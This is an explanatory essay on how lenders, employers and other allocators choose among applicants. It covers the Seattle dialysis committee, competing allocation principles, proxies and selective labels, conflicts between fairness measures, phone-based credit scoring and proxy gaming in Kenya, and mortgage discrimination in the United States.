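# Which criteria AI systems should use when they decide who gets loans, jobs, grants and investment

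## Criteria, proxies and errors in choosing who gets a scarce resource

Lenders, employers, public agencies, foundations and investors increasingly use AI systems to score, rank or choose applicants for money or work. An allocator is the person, institution or AI system that decides who receives a scarce resource. A criterion is the quality that justifies giving the resource to one applicant rather than another, such as need, likely repayment or past contribution. Allocators disagree about which criterion is right. Even after choosing one, they can rarely observe the quality when they decide. A bank cannot see whether an applicant will repay, and an employer cannot see how someone will perform in a job they have not started. Allocators therefore judge by what they can see and make mistakes, which can harm some groups more than others.

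All of this came up, with no computer involved, in Seattle in the early 1960s.

### The Seattle committee

Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed by running it through a machine. Until 1960, each connection to the machine destroyed an artery and a vein, so dialysis couldn't be used for people who would need it for life. Then Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, devised a U-shaped tube that stayed in the patient's arm and let nurses connect the machine repeatedly. People could now survive permanent kidney failure, but few could get treatment. When the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962, it had three machines and room for about nine patients, according to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought* (2010).

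The doctors did not want to choose among their own patients, so the county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous citizens to choose for them: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. They first met in the summer of 1961. The minister, John Darrah, at first refused to play God. The Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death* reports that he changed his mind when a doctor pointed out that all the candidates would otherwise die within weeks, and that the committee would only decide who got a chance to live longer.

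Much of what outsiders know about the committee comes from a long article in *Life* magazine by the journalist Shana Alexander (1962). A panel of physicians first removed everyone who was medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. The doctors advised the committee to reject children and anyone over 45, but gave it no other guidance. "We really dumped it on them," one doctor said later. The members drew up their own list of factors: age and sex, marital status and number of dependents, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential, and the names of possible references. They also decided to consider only residents of Washington State, reasoning that state taxes had paid for the research.

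Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates. The housewife thought a chemist and an accountant had the most to offer society because they had the best education. The banker answered, in Sanford's summary, that these two had provided for their families, so their deaths would burden nobody. The surgeon took a small businessman's church work as a sign of good character. The housewife added that character would help the man put up with the treatment, and the lawyer said it would also help him endure a lingering death. The committee ruled out a woman from Walla Walla because her husband couldn't afford to move the family to Seattle. It chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. Members had treated education as a reason to choose a candidate and prosperity as a reason not to, though the two usually go together.

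Alexander criticized the committee's procedure harshly but was gentle with its seven members. The committee relied on case histories written by each patient's own physician, and some physicians wrote better than others. A patient's chances also depended on who else was dying at the time. Alexander wrote that a future candidate would do well "to father a great many children, then to throw away all his money", because the members tended to favor patients with large families and no savings.

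David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier were harsher in a 1967 law review article. Sanford quotes them as calling the selection an "ethical muddle, and worse". They thought the members had measured human worth by the values of a middle-class suburb, and that the Pacific Northwest was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They also objected on legal grounds, arguing that once dialysis was no longer experimental, justice called for an open and impersonal procedure. They pointed to American shipwreck cases, in which courts and commentators had suggested that people in an overloaded lifeboat might draw lots. They did not know which method was best, but they preferred any of the alternatives to ad hoc comparisons of candidates' social worth.

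Selection also depended partly on ability to pay. According to a 1965 NBC documentary that Sanford describes, the center expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. One veteran in the film withdrew his application because he would not take charity from his neighbors.

More money ended the rationing. By 1971 state funds, private insurance and donations covered every medically eligible patient whom doctors referred to the Seattle center, and the committee stopped selecting. In October 1972 President Nixon signed a law that extended Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, to people with permanent kidney failure who qualified through their own or their parents' work record. The program had about 16,000 patients in 1974 and 437,000 by 2007, when it cost $23.9 billion. More money cannot always remove the need to choose, because only one applicant can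 fill a given job, however rich the employer is.

### Need, result, contribution and an equal chance

The committee members were arguing from different criteria, often in the same sentence. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) sort the principles for such choices into four families. The same four appear in decisions about credit, work and public money.

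One family of criteria is based on need and favors whoever is worst off. Emergency rooms work this way, and so does a cash benefit for the poorest households. Need did not affect the choice in the Seattle meeting. Two of the five patients had only a couple of weeks left, but the medical director told the members to treat all five as equally urgent, since none could hold out until another treatment center became available. Persad and colleagues object to putting the sickest first because the rule ignores whether the treatment will help, and because a person who is healthier today may end up worse off as their own illness progresses.

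Another criterion is expected result, under which the resource goes where it will do the most good. In medicine, that means saving the most lives or the most years of life. The labor leader reasoned this way when he looked for the patient least likely to give up on the treatment. A bank applies a similar criterion when it lends to people who will probably repay, but it mostly considers the benefit to itself. Ability to repay is the main consideration for a loan, whereas Persad and colleagues do not regard ability to pay as a plausible basis for allocating life-saving treatment.

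Another criterion is desert, or contribution, which means what a person has done or will do for others. Giving priority to people who once donated an organ rewards a past contribution that is a matter of record, while giving it to workers who make vaccine in an epidemic relies on a forecast. Inquiring into either kind of contribution can be intrusive and demeaning.

Finally, an allocator can give every eligible person an equal chance, usually by lottery. Persad and colleagues reject queues as a way to do this, because well-off people hear about the resource sooner, travel faster and find it easier to wait in line.

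They conclude that none of these principles is enough alone. A principle that leaves out something relevant can still form part of a mixture, but one that considers something irrelevant spoils any mixture that includes it. A lottery is the first kind. It ignores the difference between a patient who would gain 40 years and one who would gain four months, but it is quick, needs little information and is hard to corrupt.

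### Social worth or a draw

Philosophers who wrote about dialysis disagreed about whether a patient's value to society should count. Nicholas Rescher argues in *Whose Life Should We Save When Technology Is Scarce?* that it should. A hospital would first narrow the field on practical grounds, such as the prospect of success. It would then award points for life expectancy, family role, potential contributions to society and past services, giving medical and non-medical factors equal weight. Other things being equal, a mother of four would go ahead of a middle-aged bachelor, and a brilliant surgeon who will save other lives would have a case for priority over a skillful laborer. The patients with the most points would enter a lottery, because Rescher concedes that the scoring is imperfect. In earlier work quoted in Braio's *Understanding Triage*, he reasons that society "invests" a scarce resource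 in one person rather than another and may consider the probable return. On this view, an institution that declines to judge will end up choosing at random or favoring the rich and well connected.

The strongest evidence against this comes from Seattle. Nobody has a unit for comparing a promising poet with a dentist, and the people there who tried to compare such lives fell back on church work and family size. The final lottery reduces the effect of small errors among people who scored well, but it does not help anyone whom a bad score kept out of the draw.

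James Childress and the theologian Paul Ramsey would choose by lottery among all medically suitable patients. In Braio's account, Childress argues first from dignity, because ranking patients by their usefulness treats them as means to other people's ends when all have an equal right to life. He adds that patients who suspect a doctor of weighing their social value lose their reason to trust the doctor. He also argues that rational people who did not know their own talents or standing would choose a lottery, and that bad luck is easier to bear than being judged not worthy enough. If the rich faced the same lottery as everyone else, they might pay to end the shortage. Childress allows exceptions for people a community cannot do without, such as a president in wartime, but does not say where the exceptions stop.

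In a passage from his 1970 book on medical ethics, reproduced by the online library Sefaria, Ramsey argues that life should not be bartered by weighing one person's worth against another's. He also gives a reason that relies less on moral theory and that someone with quite different values could accept: "we have no way of knowing how really and truly to estimate" a person's social worth.

A lottery can pass over the person with the better claim. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, raises this objection to each of the standard arguments for lotteries. Even if lives are of equal worth, claims to a particular treatment may not be, because one patient may need it more or gain far more from it. Exact ties between claims are rare. An allocator could give people with stronger claims more tickets, but someone would then have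 to measure the strength of each claim, which a lottery is supposed to make unnecessary.

Defenders of lotteries answer that people with a weaker claim still have a claim, and that giving them a chance respects it. Fumagalli describes their strongest case, in which two claims stand at 51 to 49. Giving the resource directly to the stronger claimant leaves the other with nothing despite a nearly equal claim, whereas at 99 to 1 the loser gives up almost nothing. He replies that an allocator who can reliably tell the claims apart may still owe the resource to the stronger claimant, and that nobody has said how small the difference must be before a draw becomes fairer. His first point depends on the allocator being able to rank claims reliably. Doctors can often rank patients by medical need, but the Seattle record gives little reason to think that anyone can rank them by worth.

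Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025), in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs*, limit their case for lotteries to situations in which there is too little of the good to go round, no decisive reason favors one candidate over another, and the allocator owes the candidates impartiality. The first two conditions make a lottery permissible, and the third makes it obligatory. A decisive reason may be lacking because information is missing, for example. Lotteries are rare in health care, though *Lottery or Triage?* notes that widely cited guidance from the Covid-19 pandemic recommended a random draw among patients with similar prognoses. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) extends the case for lotteries to algorithms, arguing that people with a claim to a good should have some chance of getting it.

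The appeal to an equal right to life does not apply to loans, and a lottery among all loan applicants would leave many of the winners with debts they could not pay. Ramsey's appeal to ignorance still applies wherever an allocator's measurements are too coarse to separate the people near the cut-off.

### From "trustworthy" to payment history

Suppose a lender wants to lend to trustworthy people. Trustworthiness is the criterion, and it means something like keeping a promise even when breaking it would benefit them. No database records trustworthiness, but the lender's files show which past borrowers missed a payment, so the lender trains a model to predict "missed no payment in two years". This is the target, the recorded outcome that a model predicts in place of the criterion. When someone applies, the two years haven't passed yet, so the model has to estimate the target from proxies, which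 are things the lender can observe now, such as income and payment history.

Using a measurable target in place of the criterion already introduces substantial error. An honest borrower who falls ill and loses her wages is recorded as a failure. A borrower who would cheat anyone, but whose father covers his debts, is recorded as a success, as is a loan that defaults in month 25, just after the measurement period ends. Using proxies to predict the target adds other errors. Someone who has always paid rent in cash and has never borrowed has no payment history, however reliable they are, and applicants who find out which proxies count may change them without becoming more likely to repay.

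More data and better statistics can improve only the estimate of the target. A model might predict missed payments very well and still be a poor measure of character, because the lender trained it only to predict missed payments. The same substitution occurs in American courts. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) discusses tools that estimate a defendant's risk of recidivism, which it explains as "future arrest". The criterion is reoffending, but the target is arrest. A person who reoffends but avoids arrest therefore counts as a success, and an innocent person whom the police arrest counts as a failure.

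People also use proxies when they judge in their heads. Without any figures to support them, the Seattle surgeon inferred a patient's character from church work, and his colleague inferred from character whether a patient would survive on dialysis.

The target is also flawed because an allocator observes it only for the people it accepted, a gap in the data called selective labels. A lender that has always refused applicants without a bank account has no record of how such applicants repay. Its model must extrapolate from the people who did get loans, and they may differ in ways not recorded in their files. If a loan officer approved a man with a weak file because he made a good impression in person, the man's repayment is little evidence of how the next applicant with an equally weak file would repay.

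A lender can see when a loan goes bad, but not when someone it refused would have repaid. It can therefore keep refusing good borrowers for decades and take its low default rate as proof of good judgment. Alexander reports that both patients from the meeting she reconstructed were alive and well, but this does not show that the committee chose better than a coin toss would have, because nobody learned how the chemist would have fared on the machine. To find out, an allocator has to accept some of the people it would otherwise refuse. Choosing them by lot from those just below the cut-off gives a clean comparison, so random selection is useful here for reasons other than fairness.

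### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law distinguishes two ways a decision can wrong a group. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. A lender that adds points for being male does this, and the Seattle committee openly allowed for it by listing sex among its factors. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a lender's requirement of five years in the same job will exclude more women than men if women more often leave work to raise children. The lender may then keep the rule only if it can justify it well enough, and lack of intent is not a defense.

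Deleting the protected trait from the data removes the crudest disparate treatment, but it may leave the disparate impact unchanged, because an address or a work history can carry much of the same information. Kleinberg and colleagues analyze a scoring rule that has no access to a person's group, and they note that it can still be biased between groups.

Statisticians sometimes use the legal phrase "disparate impact" more loosely. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applies it to any penalty policy that does unintended and disproportionate harm to a group, whether or not the policy can be justified. She also warns that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so a score that passes a given statistical test may still do harm, depending on how and where people use it.

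### When measures of fairness conflict

An auditor can check whether a lender treats two groups alike by counting its errors for each group, but different ways of counting can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose a lender has two groups of 1,000 loan applicants. In the first group 800 would repay, and in the second 600 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question, so the base rates for repayment are 80% and 60%. The lender is even-handed in two respects. In each group, it approves 90% of the applicants who would repay, and 90% of those it approves do repay.

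| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Good payers who get loans (90%) | 720 | 540 |
| All loans (good payers are 90% of them) | 720 ÷ 0.9 = 800 | 540 ÷ 0.9 = 600 |
| Defaulters who get loans | 800 − 720 = 80 | 600 − 540 = 60 |
| Share of would-be defaulters who get loans | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% | 60 ÷ 400 = 15% |

Applicants who would repay are equally likely to be approved whichever group they are in, and approved applicants in both groups are equally likely to repay. But applicants who would default are more than two and a half times as likely to be approved in the first group as in the second.

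Nothing in this depends on the particular numbers. Write p for the base rate, r for the share of good payers who get loans, and v for the share of loans that borrowers repay. Good payers with loans make up r × p of the group. They are a fraction v of all the loans, so the bad loans come to r × p × (1 − v) ÷ v. Dividing by the share of would-be defaulters, 1 − p, gives:

share of would-be defaulters who get loans = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r

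When v and r are both 0.9, the last two factors multiply to 0.1. The first factor is 4 in one group and 1.5 in the other, so the product of all three is 40% in the first group and 15% in the second.

The lender can't close this gap without creating another. If it lowers the first group's rate to 15% while still lending to 720 good payers, it can lend to only 30 defaulters. The share of its loans that succeed in that group then rises from 90% to 96%, while the other group's stays at 90%. To keep both groups at 90% as well, it has to cut the number of good payers it approves in the first group from 720 to 270.

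Chouldechova derived the equation for criminal risk scores after a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both races. Both claims were correct. In the data, on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. When base rates differ that much, a score whose high-risk label is equally accurate for both groups must have unequal error rates.

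Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. Scores should mean the same thing in each group, so that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay. The average score of people who will repay should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who will default. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. A score can almost satisfy them only if prediction is almost perfect or the base rates are almost equal. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a committee of seven citizens as well as to software.

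A better model therefore reduces the conflict but does not remove it. If both of the lender's 90% figures rise to 99%, the share of would-be defaulters who get loans falls to 4% in the first group and 1.5% in the second. Many people would stop caring about a gap that small. But the ratio between the groups stays the same, because p/(1 − p) depends on the applicants, not the model. As long as the base rates differ and the lender holds the other two measures equal, the gap closes completely only when no approved borrower defaults.

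The base rates reflect wages, illness and past access to credit. They also depend on how the lender defines failure. A lender that counts one late payment as a failure may find a wider or narrower difference between the groups than a lender that counts only debts it has written off.

A real lender couldn't fill in the table either. Its records would show 800 loans and 80 defaults in the first group, and 600 loans and 60 defaults in the second, but not that 80 of the 200 people it turned away in the first group and 60 of the 400 in the second would have repaid. Of the three measures, the lender can check only the share of loans that borrowers repay from its own records. That share is 90% in both groups, so the lender looks perfectly fair by that measure.

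## Digital loans in Kenya and applicants who adapt to the score

Applicants produce much of what goes into their files, and some will supply what a lender rewards once they know or guess what it is. The lender in the examples above didn't account for this. Digital lenders in Kenya face the problem constantly, because they score people on everyday habits, some of which are very easy to change.

### Scoring people by their phones

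Credit bureaus, the companies that collect repayment records, have little or no data on many Kenyans, particularly young people and rural women, but phone companies have much more. Safaricom, the largest phone company, launched the money-transfer service M-Pesa in 2007. In 2012 it joined with a commercial bank to offer M-Shwari, which made loans of $1 to $500 and scored customers on their call records and airtime purchases. The startups Tala and Branch later launched their own lending apps. About a third of Kenyan adults now borrow from mobile-money providers. The loans can cost more than 100% a year, and default rates have reached 40%.

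*Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes how data scientists build these scores. Mwesigwa lived in Nairobi from February to November 2025, observed four startups and interviewed 30 people in and around the industry. Lenders that can't get Safaricom's records reconstruct them from borrowers' text messages. M-Pesa and the banks send a text after every transaction, so an app with permission to read a borrower's messages can piece together months of income and spending. Someone has to interpret these messages, and a data scientist at one startup, which the study calls Moonshot, once spent four hours reading them to learn how people earned money and whether they gambled.

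A new lender has no repayment records of its own, which is the most extreme form of the selective labels problem. It starts from rules that experienced loan officers make up, which one consultant called "guesswork, but expert guesswork". Moonshot's first model relied on how much money had passed through an applicant's account in six months. The startup expected people with a large cash flow to repay a loan of 500 shillings, or about $4. Borrowers repaid only around 20% of the loans. Cash flow was a reasonable proxy for their ability to repay, but a poor one for their willingness. Borrowers with plenty of cash did not mind the small penalties, and they often owed money to five or six lenders at once.

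### What lenders do about gaming

Moonshot later stopped sorting applicants into those who would default and those who wouldn't. It now gives each borrower a credit limit and raises it if the borrower behaves well, so borrowers have a reason to find out what counts as behaving well. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that customers had noticed busy accounts got higher limits. A customer can make an account busy by sending the same money back and forth. This is proxy gaming, which means changing a proxy to get a better decision without changing the quality it stands for. A job applicant may do the same by having an AI system write a résumé to suit the screening software.

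The bank responded by taking 85% of its score from the credit bureau and 15% from its own data. It also caps each loan at what the customer can afford, so account activity can't push the limit very high. Moonshot looks for suspicious patterns, such as one device sending 20 loan applications in ten days from four phone numbers. Another bank updates its models every month because borrowers' behavior changes and old correlations weaken.

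These defenses can also hurt honest applicants. Lenders turned to phone data to reach people whom the credit bureaus had missed, and a score that is 85% bureau data misses many of them again. A phone that several relatives share may look like a fraudster's. Lenders also identify borrowers by phone number, but phone companies resell unused numbers. A former engineering manager at a phone company described numbers that had passed through six or seven identities, most of them borrowers.

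Lenders usually guard against manipulation by keeping the scoring rule secret, which works best against people who aren't trying very hard. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, retell a Bloomberg story about a con man who spent months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, worked out the algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Secrecy also keeps honest applicants from learning why a lender refused them.

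The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A target here is something people are rewarded for hitting, not the recorded outcome that a model predicts. Phone habits predicted repayment when nobody was calling relatives to get a loan. Once calls help people get loans, applicants change their habits, and the lender's old data no longer describes how they behave.

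Computer scientists call the mathematical version of this problem strategic classification. An allocator announces a rule, applicants alter their features at some cost in money or effort, and the allocator tries to choose the rule that will work best after they do. Moritz Hardt and three co-authors showed in 2016 that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but they gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* uses costs of that kind. Björkegren and colleagues believe they were the first to try such a rule on real people who had a reason to game it.

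### Why unequal costs do the damage

Take one behavior that a lender rewards, such as the number of calls a person makes. Write x0 for the applicant's natural level, which is what they would do if nobody were scoring them, and x for the level they show the lender. Each unit shown earns them b. Moving away from the natural level costs (c/2)(x − x0)², so a small change is cheap and a large one disproportionately expensive. The applicant chooses x to make this as large as possible:

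b × x − (c/2)(x − x0)²

One more unit always brings in b, while its cost, c(x − x0), grows with the distance already moved. The applicant stops where the two are equal, at

x = x0 + b/c

Applicant B has a higher natural level than applicant A, and the lender would prefer B, but B finds it ten times as hard to change.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural level, x0 | 10 | 11 |
| Cost of changing, c | 1 | 10 |
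| Level shown when b = 2 | 10 + 2/1 = 12 | 11 + 2/10 = 11.2 |
| Level shown when b = 1 | 10 + 1/1 = 11 | 11 + 1/10 = 11.1 |

With b = 2, A overtakes B because the score now partly measures how easily each applicant can fake it. If c were 1 for both, they would show 12 and 13, and the lender could subtract 2 from each to recover their natural levels. The applicants would have wasted some effort, but the ranking would still be correct. When c differs between them, the lender can't correct both scores by subtracting the same number. A lender that knows only the average change, 1.1, would estimate A's natural level at 10.9 and B's at 10.1, and would still prefer the wrong applicant.

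Halving the reward restores the correct order of the two applicants, because A then has less reason to fake. The order reverses only when b is above about 1.1. But a lower weight also makes the score less responsive to real differences between applicants, so the lender has to balance the two effects.

### Choosing weights that expect a response

An ordinary regression finds the balance for a world in which nobody responds. Write y for the decision the lender would make if it knew everything about the applicant, and a for a constant. The regression looks at past applicants and picks the a and b that minimize the average of

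(y − a − b × x0)²

The robust method replaces the natural level with the level people will show once the rule is in force:

(y − a − b × (x0 + b/c))²

The weight b now appears twice, because raising it changes both how the lender reads the behavior and how people behave. The lender estimates how c varies across the population and averages over that variation, so it doesn't need to know c for each applicant. With several behaviors, c becomes a table of costs, which can account for cases where changing one behavior makes another easier to change.

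The method usually reduces the weight on behaviors that are easy to fake, since some people tend to fake these much more than others. It doesn't automatically drop them, because they may still carry information. A behavior's weight can even rise if the people who are good at faking it are also the ones the lender wants. If nobody can fake anything, b/c is zero and the method produces the same result as the ordinary regression.

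Björkegren and colleagues compare the ordinary rule with the robust one in a simulation where faking is ten times as hard for a random half of the population. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on data collected before anyone responded to it, and about 4,200 once people responded. The robust rule had an error of 7.3 on the old data, so it would look like a bad model in the usual kind of test, but its error was 6.9 when people responded. The researchers chose the simulation's parameters to make the effect large.

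Frequent retraining, like the monthly updates at the Nairobi bank, did not solve the problem in the simulation. The retrained rule stopped using the behavior that people had been faking. People then stopped faking it, so it looked predictive again, and the next rule used it again. The error swung between roughly 1,500 and 4,200 in the first few rounds, and after a thousand rounds it still swung between about 1,100 and 8,400. In other settings, retraining can settle on a stable rule, though sometimes a worse one than the robust rule.

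A lender that adopts the robust rule also has to stick to it. Once the lower weights have discouraged faking, the data will look more trustworthy, and the lender will be tempted to raise the weights again. Frankel and Kartik suggest in *Improving Information* that a search engine or a government can commit in advance to putting less weight on such data. In a competitive credit market, lenders settle on whatever weights best fit their current data, so they may need government policy or an agreement among themselves to keep the weights low.

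### The experiment in Nairobi

To test whether this works on real people, Björkegren and colleagues built a mock loan app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

The app ran in the background, as lenders' apps do, and recorded more than 1,000 features of how each person used the phone. Because Kenyan financial regulations ruled out real loans, the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income or intelligence test score. Predicting income is also a realistic task, since aid programs have used phone data to find poor households. EconPapers lists the study in the *American Economic Review*, volume 116, issue 9 (2026). The figures below come from the October 2025 version.

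In some weeks participants received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally behaved. In other weeks the app paid each person for one randomly chosen behavior, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, which showed how easily people could change that behavior. By the model's estimates, an extra cent per text would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while an extra cent per call would lead to only about two more calls. Incoming calls and texts were harder to fake than outgoing ones. People also differed in how easily they could fake behavior, though less than A and B do. Someone near the top of the range found it about twice as easy as someone near the bottom.

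The last stage, in late 2019 and January 2020, tested complete scoring rules. A typical message offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner. The experiment randomly varied whether the app used an ordinary rule or a robust one, and whether the participant could see it. People who saw the rule got the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders. The appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives an example: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus another 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

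The ordinary rule for income rewarded making calls and receiving texts, and penalized sending texts. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls, cut the penalty for sent texts by about three quarters, and replaced received texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

When people had to guess the rule, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior, across all the predicted characteristics, went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when the rule was disclosed. The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid and what it would have paid based on the person's true characteristic.

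| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing it would raise error by only 9.3% over the hidden ordinary rule, so the switch removes about 59% of the increase caused by disclosure. The robust rule was 11% more accurate than the ordinary one when both were disclosed, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Its advantage was only 2% when both were hidden, which could easily be noise. Its advantage on income alone could easily be noise too.

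This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence of how much a lender would gain. The phone data predicted very little, with a handful of behaviors explaining under 3% of the variation in income. Björkegren and colleagues also preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably, which they acknowledge favors cases sensitive to manipulation. Their model had predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule, but the actual error was $4.64, so people gamed it much less than expected. Borrowers who need money for school fees might try harder. They would also have more than a week to work out a hidden rule, as the con man with the SIM cards did.

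It is sometimes possible to estimate how hard a behavior is to change without running an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, most of them online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviors. The guesses matched the experimental measurements only loosely, with a correlation of 0.30. In simulation, using the guesses in decision rules still substantially improved predictions of income, but made almost no difference to predictions of intelligence.

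### Gaming, improvement and what poor applicants cannot change

In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named the hope of a larger digital loan as one of their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile-money account. They are responding to the score, but it would be odd to call them all cheats, because savings can repay a loan. Someone who saves more to please a lender may become a safer borrower, which would not happen if they only sent fewer texts in the evening.

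The robust method ignores this difference because it treats y, the right decision about an applicant, as fixed, and so counts every change in behavior as a distortion. That was reasonable in Nairobi, because making phone calls for a week didn't change anyone's intelligence. It is less reasonable for loans. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have studied rules for people who can put their effort into either improvement or gaming. In their classroom example, students can raise their grades by studying or by copying answers, and the teacher tries to weight tests and homework so that studying is the better way to raise a grade. A lender can similarly reward behavior that makes repayment more likely, but it then needs to know what causes repayment, and it can't learn that from a correlation in old data.

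Another objection to preferring proxies that are hard to fake is that they may be hard to fake because they cost money. In Nairobi, sending texts was among the easiest behaviors to change. Using more social media or office apps was among the hardest, and receiving calls from more people during working hours was also harder than sending texts. A person with an old phone, little data and few business contacts can't easily do any of these harder things, honestly or not. A lender that looked only for proxies nobody can fake would end up using age and place of birth, which would stop applicants from gaming the score but might discriminate against some of them.

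A defender of the method can argue that the ordinary rule treats poor people no better. It uses whatever predicts best, including signs of wealth, and also rewards people who are good at gaming. Participants with advanced technical skills found faking 9% easier than others did. In the worked example, the ordinary rule hurts B, who lacks the means to fake, and a lower weight helps. But lowering the weight doesn't help an applicant whose natural level is low because they are poor. The accuracy figures from Nairobi are averages over all participants, so they don't show whether poorer people gained or lost.

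A rule that resists faking may also leave applicants with less recourse, meaning fewer changes they can make to turn a refusal into an acceptance. Lenders can partly avoid this by choosing proxies that are easy to improve honestly but hard to fake. Repaying a very small first loan comes close to meeting both conditions, and Moonshot's low starting limits let borrowers do this. A borrower can still game the system by repaying several small loans in order to default on a large one.

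## Mortgages and consumer loans in the United States

American lenders have decades of repayment records, so unlike the Nairobi startups they seldom have to guess which features predict default. But in 2023 they refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to federal data cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Part of the gap remains among applicants with similar credit scores, incomes, debts and loan sizes.

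An algorithm might narrow the gap, because it doesn't react to an applicant's face or accent and can use more data than a loan officer has time to read. It might also widen the gap by identifying more precisely which customers a lender can profitably refuse or overcharge.

### Prices, approvals and thin files

In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Robert Bartlett and three co-authors compared online and face-to-face mortgage lenders, using loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The companies set their guarantee fees using a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan compared with the value of the home). Lenders pay the same fee to cover default risk for every borrower in a given cell of the grid, so differences in interest rates within that cell must have another cause.

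The 2019 version of "Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era" found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest than comparable borrowers on purchase loans, or about $237 in the first year of a $300,000 mortgage. The gap at online lenders was about 40% smaller, and these lenders did not discriminate in approvals. In the version published in 2022, online lenders' price gaps were about the same as other lenders' on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. One likely explanation for the price gaps is that lenders charge more to people who don't shop around. Software can learn to do this as well as a loan officer can if it is designed to maximize profit rather than predict repayment.

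In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and three co-authors predicted defaults on past American mortgages with a traditional statistical model and with machine learning, which can find more complicated patterns. Machine learning was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from it. In a simulated market where lenders set interest rates using machine learning instead of the traditional model, slightly more people got loans and the gaps in approvals shrank a little, but the gaps in interest rates grew.

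Fuster and his co-authors attribute most of the effect to the machine-learning model's greater flexibility, rather than to its ability to infer each borrower's race from the other data. A flexible model might learn, for instance, that a low income is much riskier when the down payment is also small. If that combination is more common in one group, the model will rate more of that group's borrowers as risky, however thoroughly race is hidden.

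In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that standard credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit files contain less information. When files are thin, a lender can't easily tell reliable borrowers from unreliable ones, so it treats both as average for people with such files and refuses both if that average is below its cut-off. They estimate that making the scores equally precise for every group would cut the disparity in mortgage approvals by about half. Lenders can't achieve this by changing the model if the files lack the necessary information.

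### Lending on education and employment

Some lenders use alternative data, meaning information that credit bureaus don't normally collect, to try to assess applicants with little credit history. Upstart, an online lending company, includes applicants' education and employment in its lending model. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes most consumer credit rules, told Upstart that CFPB staff had no plans to pursue a discrimination case over the model. In return, Upstart had to test the model and report the results.

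In a comparison that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published in 2019, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. This widened access to credit, but raising every group's approvals by a similar percentage doesn't close the gap between their approval rates. If a lender approves 40% of one group and 20% of another, raising both rates by a quarter gives 50% and 25%, so the difference grows from 20 percentage points to 25.

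Marco Di Maggio and two co-authors reached a similar result in *Invisible Primes* (2022), using records from a large lending platform. A traditional model would have raised applicants' chance of rejection by 70%. The people who gained most had low credit scores and short credit histories but rarely defaulted. The platform avoided part of the selective labels problem by lending to people a traditional model would have rejected.

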